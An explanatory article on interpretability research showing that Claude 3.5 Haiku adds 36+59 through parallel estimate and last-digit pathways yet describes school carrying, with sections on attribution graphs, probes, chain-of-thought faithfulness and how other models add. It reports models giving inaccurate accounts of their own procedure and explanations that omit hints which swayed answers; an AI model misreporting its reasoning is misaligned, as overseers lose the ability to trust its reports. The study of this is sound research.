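# Mismatch between language models' stated procedures and their internal computation

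## Stated procedures, internal computation and how each is observed

The AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. When researchers at the company asked it for 36+59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal activity on this exchange and found a different procedure, in which one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

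The model's account of carrying is its *stated procedure*, the steps it reported following. Its *internal computation* is the set of operations inside the model that caused the answer. A *mismatch* occurs when the stated procedure differs from the internal computation it is meant to describe. Anyone can read a stated procedure, but observing an internal computation takes special instruments, so a claim of mismatch is only as reliable as those instruments.

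### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the position just after "36+59=" can draw on both numbers. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a bank of simple units called neurons that transform the information within each position. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

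h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream after attention has added its share. The values at any point in this process are the model's activations. One trip from the first layer to the last is a *forward pass*. It ends in a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

A long reply takes many forward passes, and each pass can use the words that earlier passes produced. With a one-word reply such as 95, all the computation that led to the answer happened in the model's activations before any of it appeared, so there are no intermediate words to examine. The answer alone is consistent with several procedures. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that the model might have memorised a huge addition table or followed the longhand method that children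 learn at school.

A model can take several steps to produce a single word, because its layers run in sequence and later ones can build on the results of earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found an intermediate representation of Texas inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

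When a user asks the model how it got 95, the model runs new forward passes to answer. Attention gives these passes access to the activations at earlier positions as well as to the words, so traces of the original computation are still available. Readers cannot tell from the wording of the reply whether the model used these traces or simply produced the explanation that people usually write for a sum.

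### The carry algorithm

The procedure that Claude 3.5 Haiku described is school column addition. On 36+59 it runs as follows:

1. Write 36 above 59, so that 6 and 9 share the ones column and 3 and 5 share the tens column.
2. Add the ones: 6+9=15.
3. Write 5 in the ones place and carry 1, which stands for ten, into the tens column.
4. Add the tens and the carry: 3+5+1=9.
5. Write 9 in the tens place. The result is 95.

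Suppose we add two numbers with tens digits a₁ and b₁ and ones digits a₀ and b₀. The carry c is 1 if a₀+b₀ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The ones digit of the sum is a₀+b₀−10c, and the rest of the sum is a₁+b₁+c.

The algorithm must add the ones column before the tens column, because step 4 uses c. The carry is the only information that passes between the columns, and the algorithm never estimates the total. Forgetting the carry produces a recognisable error, an answer of 85. A model that actually carried should have an internal state that represents c. It should compute that state from the last digits and use it to determine the tens digit, and if an experimenter switched the state off, the answer should drop by ten.

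### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers looking for such a state have mostly worked with *features*, patterns of activation that they can link to a recognisable property, such as "ends in 6". In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that activity in a feature predicts the property and that changing that activity changes the associated behaviour.

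In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a *transcoder*, to find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

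Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, which is easier to read than the original but less accurate. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easy ones. To correct the replacement model on a single prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder missed. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt because it is built to, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

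An *attribution graph* maps this corrected model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

that is, how active the source is multiplied by how strongly it feeds the target. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see which earlier features turned it on and by how much. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, at a cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour it explains, and then label and group the remaining features by hand.

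Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended where it did. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that transcoders reproduce arithmetic less faithfully than factual recall. For two-digit addition, however, there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot a feature's activity on every pair and check its label against all of them.

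Some researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced computations through a model's own neurons and found that these neurons were as sparse a basis as one common type of learned feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence for tangled neurons. If they are right, later work may not need transcoders. That would not by itself overturn the finding about 36+59, because the evidence for it includes experiments on the original model.

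### Interventions and probes

In those experiments, called *interventions*, the researcher changes an activation partway through a forward pass, lets the rest of the pass run, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features made Claude 3.5 Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made it answer "Sacramento". Changing the model's representation of the state changed its answer, so the model was using that representation to choose the city.

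Interventions also test how reliable the graphs are in general. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that their graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers downstream, but much less well many layers downstream. Broad claims about what each pathway does are therefore safer than detailed ones. If switching off part of the model leaves the answer unchanged, that part may still have contributed to the answer, because a second pathway may have compensated for its loss.

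A *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, gives weaker evidence. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but they may also contain a great deal that later layers never use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between available and used information as well established. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had given the wrong value out of roughly fifty candidates.

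Researchers can be fooled especially easily when they look for a carry in a model's activations. A sum needs a carry exactly when the last digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more. A simple probe takes a weighted sum of activations and applies a threshold, so it can detect the carry from any activations that encode the sizes of those two digits, even if the model never carries anything. To show that a model carries, a researcher would have to alter the supposed carry and see the tens digit of the answer change.

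### Explanations after the answer and working before it

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its account of the sum only after it had answered, so the account is an *after-the-fact explanation* and cannot have helped produce 95. *Written working*, usually called chain of thought, comes before the answer. If the model had first written that 6+9=15 and that it was carrying 1, later forward passes could have used that 1 from the text. The written steps would then have been part of the computation as well as a description of it.

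A model's written steps are not necessarily part of the computation that produces its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) covers cases in which the model settles on an answer before it starts writing its reasoning, so the written reasoning does not produce the answer. One way to check for this is to cut the reasoning short or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. According to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), a model whose answer changes is less likely to be rationalising, but it may still rely on computation that it never wrote down.

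Researchers do not always distinguish reasoning written before an answer from an explanation written after it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's account of carrying among the failures of chain of thought, although the model wrote it after its answer. This matters because one of the paper's conditions for a *faithful* explanation is that the conclusion depend on the stated reasoning. If that means the written words, an explanation written afterward fails even if it is accurate, because the answer came first. The fair test for such an explanation is whether the model took the steps it describes.

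A faithful explanation also doesn't have to mention everything. By the same paper's definition, it has to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate to one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account leaves out hundreds of active features, which is acceptable, but it is wrong at the level of detail it uses, that of digits and a carry.

### Factors and steps

That definition combines reporting the *factors* that influenced an answer with reporting the *steps* that turned the inputs into the output. A model or a person can do one of these tasks much better than the other.

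Much of the best-known evidence against models' explanations concerns factors that influence their answers. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount in the chain-of-thought paper, Turpin and co-authors arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. The models chose that letter more often and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and co-authors added a suggested answer to the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people, the classic evidence for confabulation (sincere but false accounts of one's own behaviour), also dealt largely with unnoticed influences.

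An experimenter can test a model's report of which factors influenced its answer without examining its internals, by removing the hint or reordering the options and asking again. A report of the steps the model followed is harder to test. Two procedures that give the same answer to every sum can't be distinguished by their answers, and although characteristic errors can offer clues, identifying the procedure generally requires examining the internal computation. The model's account of how it added 36+59 is a report of steps. It names the right inputs, which are the only ones in the question, but misdescribes what the model did with them. How well a model reports the influence of hints is therefore a poor guide to how well it reports its arithmetic, and vice versa.

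When a model's stated steps turn out to be false, two questions remain. The first is whether a model's descriptions of its own procedure carry any information about its internal computation beyond what an outsider could have guessed from the problem. The second is whether the model reasoned, in the sense that an orderly computation led from 36 and 59 to 95, whatever it wrote afterwards.

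## Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and says it carried the one

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the "calc:" to do the sum. They included it because a smaller 18-layer model they also studied adds much better with it, and they wanted to compare the two on the same prompt. Both models showed the same structure, with clearer patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

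### How the model reaches 95

The model produces its answer at the equals sign, after reading both numbers at earlier positions. In simplified form, the attribution graph has these stages:

1. At the positions of the two numbers, input features respond to each number's exact value, its rough size and its last digit.
2. Attention brings this information to the equals sign. There, "add" features each respond to one of the numbers, for example "add something near 57" or "add something ending in 9".
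3. Lookup features respond to particular pairings. One responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.
4. Sum features respond to properties of the result. The rough pairing activates "the sum is near 92", and the pairing of last digits activates "the sum ends in 5".
5. Together, these activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

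The numbers in the rough labels are approximate centres of ranges, so they don't add up exactly (36 and 60 make 96, not 92). The last-digit pathway is exact. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model, like many people, has memorised the addition table for single digits, and it looks up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.

Neither pathway could produce the answer alone. An estimate near 92 is consistent with 91 or 93 as well as 95, and a last digit of 5 leaves ten possible numbers below 100.

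### Why this procedure needs no carry

In column addition, the carry adds the overflow from the ones column to the tens column. Claude 3.5 Haiku can get the sum without a carry because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, as is any other estimate between 90 and 100.

The argument works for any sum. Let S be the true sum, d its last digit and e an estimate less than 5 away from S. Any other number ending in d differs from S by at least 10, so it is more than 5 away from e. S is therefore the only number ending in d within 5 of e, whether or not the sum involves a carry.

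The tens digits alone would not give a good enough estimate. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can total anything from 80 to 98. The middle of that range is 89, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, the same wrong answer a pupil gets by forgetting the carry. The model's rough features respond to sizes such as "near 36" and "near 60", which partly reflect the last digits. This makes the estimate high enough to include the ten that a pupil would carry, but the model gets it from the sizes of the whole numbers, without input from the last-digit pathway.

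This account simplifies the graph, which also contains a pathway of intermediate precision. Each active feature raises or lowers the scores of possible outputs. The "near 92" features raise a range of numbers, the "ends in 5" features raise both 85 and 95, and 95 scores highest because both sets of features raise it. The model does not settle on one estimate and then search for the nearest candidate. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers.

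### Operand plots and lookup features

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active, which can mislead them. Ameisen and colleagues thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because the next number in such passages tended to end in 5. For addition they had a better tool, the *operand plot*, a square grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Each of its 10,000 cells shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for one sum, from 0+0 to 99+99.

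On the grid, a feature for sums near 92 makes a diagonal band, because cells along a diagonal have the same total. A feature that is active when one of the numbers is a certain size makes a stripe. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 makes a lattice of evenly spaced points, at 6+9, 16+9, 6+19 and so on, whereas a feature for every sum ending in 5 would make parallel diagonals. Each plot shows every case within two-digit addition where the feature is active.

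A feature that tracked the carry would be easy to recognise on such a plot. It would be active whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 4,500 of the 10,000 sums, so its active points would form a triangle in every ten-by-ten block. Ameisen and colleagues describe no feature with this pattern.

The lookup features are there because of a limit on what a model can compute in one step. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that an "ends in 5" feature read the two last digits directly. It would have to be active for 6+9 and for 7+8. Write f(a) and g(b) for the contributions of the digits a and b, and set the threshold at zero. Whatever the contributions are,

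[f(6) + g(9)] + [f(7) + g(8)] = [f(6) + g(8)] + [f(7) + g(9)].

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 6+8, which ends in 4, or to 7+9, which ends in 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup feature avoids the constraint by responding to a single pair of digits, and a later "ends in 5" feature can then combine the results of several lookups. The researchers found this arrangement when they examined the connections between features across all two-digit sums. Features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 plus 9, the feature for 7 plus 8 and others like them.

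The model's architecture did not prevent it from carrying, because a feature can detect in one step that the last digits add up to 10 or more.

### Changing the pathways

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal activity, a stronger change than switching them off.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit pathway, including the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5. The "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. In column addition, by contrast, the tens column depends on the carry from the ones column.

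The method guaranteed some of this agreement. The researchers held part of the model fixed while they made each change, so the effects on features in that part had to match the graph's predictions. They also held the attention patterns at their original values and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the same technique, give most weight to changes in the model's output, which these choices do not guarantee.

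Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model confidently answer 98. The last digit became 8, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. If the same pattern held for "ends in 9", suppressing those features should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact digits, but both interventions changed the last digit and left the tens digit at 9.

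The simplified account does not easily explain the answer of 98, because an estimate of 92 is closer to 88 than to 98. The researchers' addition graphs include features for sums that begin with particular digits, and those for 9 would favour 98. The model evidently has more information about the size of the sum than a single estimate of 92.

Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answer over a range of 5, a narrower spread than when the later features for sums ending in 95 were suppressed. The narrower spread is what one would expect if the model had lost the last digit but kept a fairly good estimate of the total.

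These outputs alone do not rule out a carry. If the model behaves as though both last digits were 9, column addition also gives 98, because 9 plus 9 needs a carry. A sharper test would replace the lookup features for 6 and 9 with features for two digits that need no carry, such as 1 and 2. Column addition would then give 83, because no extra ten would reach the tens column. The two pathways would give 93, the number ending in 3 closest to the estimate. Without such a result, the case against a carry depends mainly on the graph, which has a working route to 95 and no identified carry feature.

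### The same features outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a column of costs that rose by $8,970 a row. The last entry was $26,880, and the feature was active as the model predicted that the next entry would begin with 35.

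The researchers studied a third case, an academic citation, in more detail. The model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers had also seen in ordinary sums. These worked together with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

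The model can also use the result of a lookup without outputting it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continued with 27. The features for 4 plus 5 pushed it to output 9, but other features, which respond to the type of expression, indicated that a multiplication remained, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate result.

A memorised response to the string "36+59" could not explain these cases. The model has a general mechanism for adding last digits and uses it wherever a text requires addition. Researchers have not yet explained how it recognises that a citation or a table requires addition.

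### The model's description of the sum

Most users ask for a sum in conversation, where the model might use a different procedure from the one it used on "calc: 36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues therefore computed a second graph for the exchange in which the model gave its explanation. They traced back from the answer 95 and found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as before, so readers can compare the explanation with the mechanism in the same conversation.

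When asked to explain briefly how it got the answer, the model wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", and gave the last step as 3+5+1=9. The table compares each part of this explanation with what the researchers found.

| Stated step | Closest counterpart in the internal computation |
|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6+9=15 | Lookup features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate "the sum ends in 5". |
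| Carry the 1 | The researchers identified no carry. The estimate of the total already reflects the overflow from the ones. |
| Add the tens: 3+5+1=9 | The researchers identified no separate addition of 3, 5 and 1. Rough-size features for the whole numbers activate "the sum is near 92". |
| Result: 95 | The estimate and the last digit jointly favour 95. |

The first step of the model's explanation is partly right. The model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but it did not use the 1 in 15. The explanation is wrong about the tens digit, which the model did not find by carrying the 1 and adding the tens column. It also omits the model's estimate of the sum, which was the main reason the model answered 95 rather than 85.

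The correct part is weak evidence that the explanation drew on the model's internal computation. Almost any explanation of 36+59 will mention 6 and 9, even one written by someone who has never looked inside the model. An accurate description of the estimate would have been much stronger evidence, because the standard method doesn't include one.

### Why the explanation describes a different method

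Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through *backpropagation*, which works out how to adjust each of its internal weights to reduce its errors.

Backpropagation trains the model to explain addition as well as to do it, so the difference between the two comes from what the training text contains. People usually describe carrying when they write about how they added two numbers, so a model that learns to predict such passages learns to describe carrying too. A bare "36+59=95" contains only the answer, so training on it rewards any internal procedure that produces 95. Training on either kind of text does not reward the model for matching its explanation to the procedure it developed.

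This would explain why the account is so fluent and conventional, and why improving the model's arithmetic might not improve its description of it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into this ability, meaning that it cannot say how it adds.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The second graph starts from the answer 95, so it does not show what led the model to write "carried the 1" a few lines later. The model might have drawn only on familiar textbook language, or it might have used some of its earlier activations and described them in the standard terms. In its own summary, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning.

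Researchers could test the imitation account by training two similar models on the same bare sums but different explanations. One model's training texts would show people adding by carrying, and the other's would show people estimating the total and then fixing the last digit. If the two models developed the same internal procedure but described it differently, that would support the account. Researchers could also trace the internal computation that produces the word "carried" in a model's explanation.

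### Limits of the evidence

Lindsey and colleagues report one exchange about one sum. They do not report how often Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying across repeated attempts, or how it answered other wordings of the question. The exchange shows that a model can add in one way and describe another, but not how often this happens, even for addition in the same model.

The researchers say their published cases are a sample biased by what their tools could reveal. They present the cases as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, not that those mechanisms are typical.

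The tools also miss part of the computation. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged across layers, which measures how far its reconstruction of the MLP outputs falls short of the real ones. This figure is not specific to addition, so it does not show how much of the addition mechanism is missing, but the mechanism may include operations that the graph does not identify. In one bad case, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

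Attribution graphs don't explain why a model attended where it did, which in some tasks is the main thing a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph showed that the model picked the option it had marked as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the correct answer. This gap matters less for the sum of 36 and 59, because the features in the graph already account for both the size of the answer and its last digit.

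Attribution graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. A model could in principle have a "no carry" feature and carry whenever that feature is off. A graph of 36+59 alone would miss this feature, because the sum needs a carry. The operand plots reduce this risk because they cover thousands of sums that need no carry, on which the feature would be active.

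Grouping features also involves some judgement. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They found none, because the transcoder had divided the concept among narrower features. Researchers therefore group related features by hand, so a diagram with one box for "the sum is near 92" reflects their decisions as well as the model's structure. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups for their reported interventions before measuring the effects, which limits how far they could have chosen groups to fit the results.

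*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that several common methods for interpreting neural networks, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For 36+59, the obvious alternative is column addition, and an experiment with digits that need no carry would test it directly. The existing evidence is still much better than a plausible diagram. Haiku can add, which a network with random weights cannot, and when the researchers studying Haiku changed features with specific arithmetical labels, its answer changed in mostly intelligible ways.

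### Later models and a return to neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and newer models may add differently and describe their methods better or worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do more in its activations may have developed other ways of adding.

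Repeating the test on a newer model would require tracing how the model computes a sum and having it explain that sum in the same conversation. The tracing is no longer confined to one company, since Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of internal patterns in newer Claude models, each linked to a word the model is disposed to say. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to work out 3²−2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence. The pattern for "nine" appeared first and the pattern for "seven" appeared in later layers, although the model wrote neither word. Models could report what these patterns contained much better than the rest of their processing.

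This finding concerns intermediate results, and a model might report the nine correctly while misdescribing how it squared 3. The technique may also be poorly suited to the states that matter in 36+59. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that the technique finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "nine", which excludes "a sum near 92 that ends in 5".

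A researcher tracing the sum today might also use the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared the two, keeping only neurons that were active above some threshold, and the features did better on every measure. Work on neurons from November 2026 weakens the case for using transcoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will fire. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow a computation from one layer to the next. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they steered models with neurons about as well as with trained methods,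 so interventions do not require a transcoder either.

The main findings of Shone and Dunlap's two papers concern factual recall and safety applications, not addition. Tracing 36+59 through neurons might well show different intermediate steps, because a cross-layer feature can merge work that the model spreads over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced that chain to features in the first layer. A neuron-level trace could reveal similar chains between "ends in 6" and "ends in 5".

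The division into rough size and last digit is less likely to disappear, because Nikankin and co-authors had already found heuristics of both kinds in other language models. Ameisen and colleagues borrowed the operand plot from them; Nikankin and co-authors had used it on individual neurons.

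## How other models add, and whether any of them carry

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its arithmetic only if it did not carry, and no experiment has yet ruled out that it carried. Researchers have also studied the internal computation other models use to add, mostly in open models, whose weights anyone can download. These studies can show whether adding without carrying is unique to one model, but they cannot show a mismatch because they don't examine how models describe their addition.

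### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, Nikankin and co-authors proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They found a sparse set of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the two numbers or in the result. Some neurons respond when the result falls in a certain range, such as 200 to 290. Others respond when the result has a certain remainder, such as 4 after division by 5. Each neuron raises the scores of all the answers that fit its pattern, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total score.

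For 36+59, a neuron for results in the nineties would boost the ten answers from 90 to 99. Neurons for odd results and for multiples of 5 would each boost many more, but only 95 fits all three patterns, and no step of this procedure needs a carry.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Meta's Llama 3 8B uses largely the same neurons whether a sum appears as bare symbols, Python code or a word problem. The model sometimes solved a sum as a word problem or a line of code but failed on the same sum in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. Findings about bare sums therefore probably apply to sums in other forms too.

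The heuristics are weaker evidence that no neuron tracks a carry. The researchers sorted neurons into families they had chosen in advance, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns, none of which includes a carry neuron. They labelled nearly all the shared addition neurons, but required a match of only 0.6, so some of these neurons may also do other things.

### Numbers on circles

A neuron that responds to a remainder fires at regular intervals along the number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same regularity in how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the activations for a number a roughly fit the formula

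helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ,

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

Each pair of cosine and sine places a on a circle, and the numbers go around it once every T steps, where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. The first entry is a itself, which rises steadily, so with a single circle the numbers would be arranged like the steps of a spiral staircase. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the data, maps these nine quantities to the model's activations.

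To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Using the model's real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

Addition on a circle is rotation, as when a clock's hour hand starts at 9, moves on by 6 hours and stops at 3. If a sits at the angle 2πa/T, the position of a+b follows from two standard identities:

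cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T),

sin(2π(a+b)/T) = sin(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) + cos(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T).

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add in this way, by what researchers call the "Clock" algorithm. For 36+59, the rotations are as follows, in fractions of a full turn:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd. |
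| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0, after one full turn | The sum is a multiple of 5. |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10, after one full turn | The sum ends in 5. |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The sum is 95, or differs from it by a multiple of 100. |

This method adds 36 and 59 without carrying a ten from one circle to another. On the circle of period 10, 6+9 goes past a full turn and ends at the same point as 2+3. On the circle of period 100, the rotations for 36 and 59 already include the 6 and the 9.

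In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for possible answers.

The evidence that models represent numbers on circles is stronger than the evidence that they add by rotating around those circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the Clock algorithm largely from the helix for a+b that appears at the final position, but another computation could produce the same helix. They mention a rival "Pizza" algorithm, which other researchers had found in some small networks. In principle, a model could also carry first and then represent the result on circles.

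### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced more of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February, rather than moving six steps round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions like this into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

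Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the MLP left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own work, uses 6+8 as an example. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. Circles with larger periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. In school addition, the 1 in 14 is a carry, but neurons in the same layer of Llama cannot feed one another, so no group of them can pass a 1 to the next.

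The small circles make the answer precise. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on a large circle, so it leaves several candidates, as Haiku's estimate of size does. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, the model's probability shifted towards the numbers next to the right answer.

Goodfire calls this account "compelling, but incomplete". The 28 neurons alone do worst when both numbers are large, so the researchers have probably missed some neurons with long periods. They also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving its position on them.

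### Swapping one digit at a time

The position of 95 on a circle divided into hundredths depends on both its digits, but Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that models also handle the columns of a sum separately. Using three-digit sums in Llama 3 8B and three other models, they identified the neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs in each column. They then copied the activity of one column's neurons from a source sum into a base sum.

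If the base problem is 347+231=578 and the source problem is 261+512=773, copying the units neurons from the source to the base should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of pairs for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

They then tried swaps that should introduce a carry. The base was again 347+231=578, but the source was 347+415=762, whose units add up to 12. If the model derives a carry from its units result, the new 12 should add one to the tens digit and give 582. If the units neurons supply only a last digit, the answer should be 572. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A swap in the tens column likewise favoured 528 over 628.

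This is close to the experiment missing from the Haiku case, and it is evidence against a carry that passes from the units result to the tens. The model could still compute a carry separately, using the original numbers, and the swap would not have affected it. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such a mechanism exists, but their method was unlikely to find it because they selected the neurons using only sums without carries.

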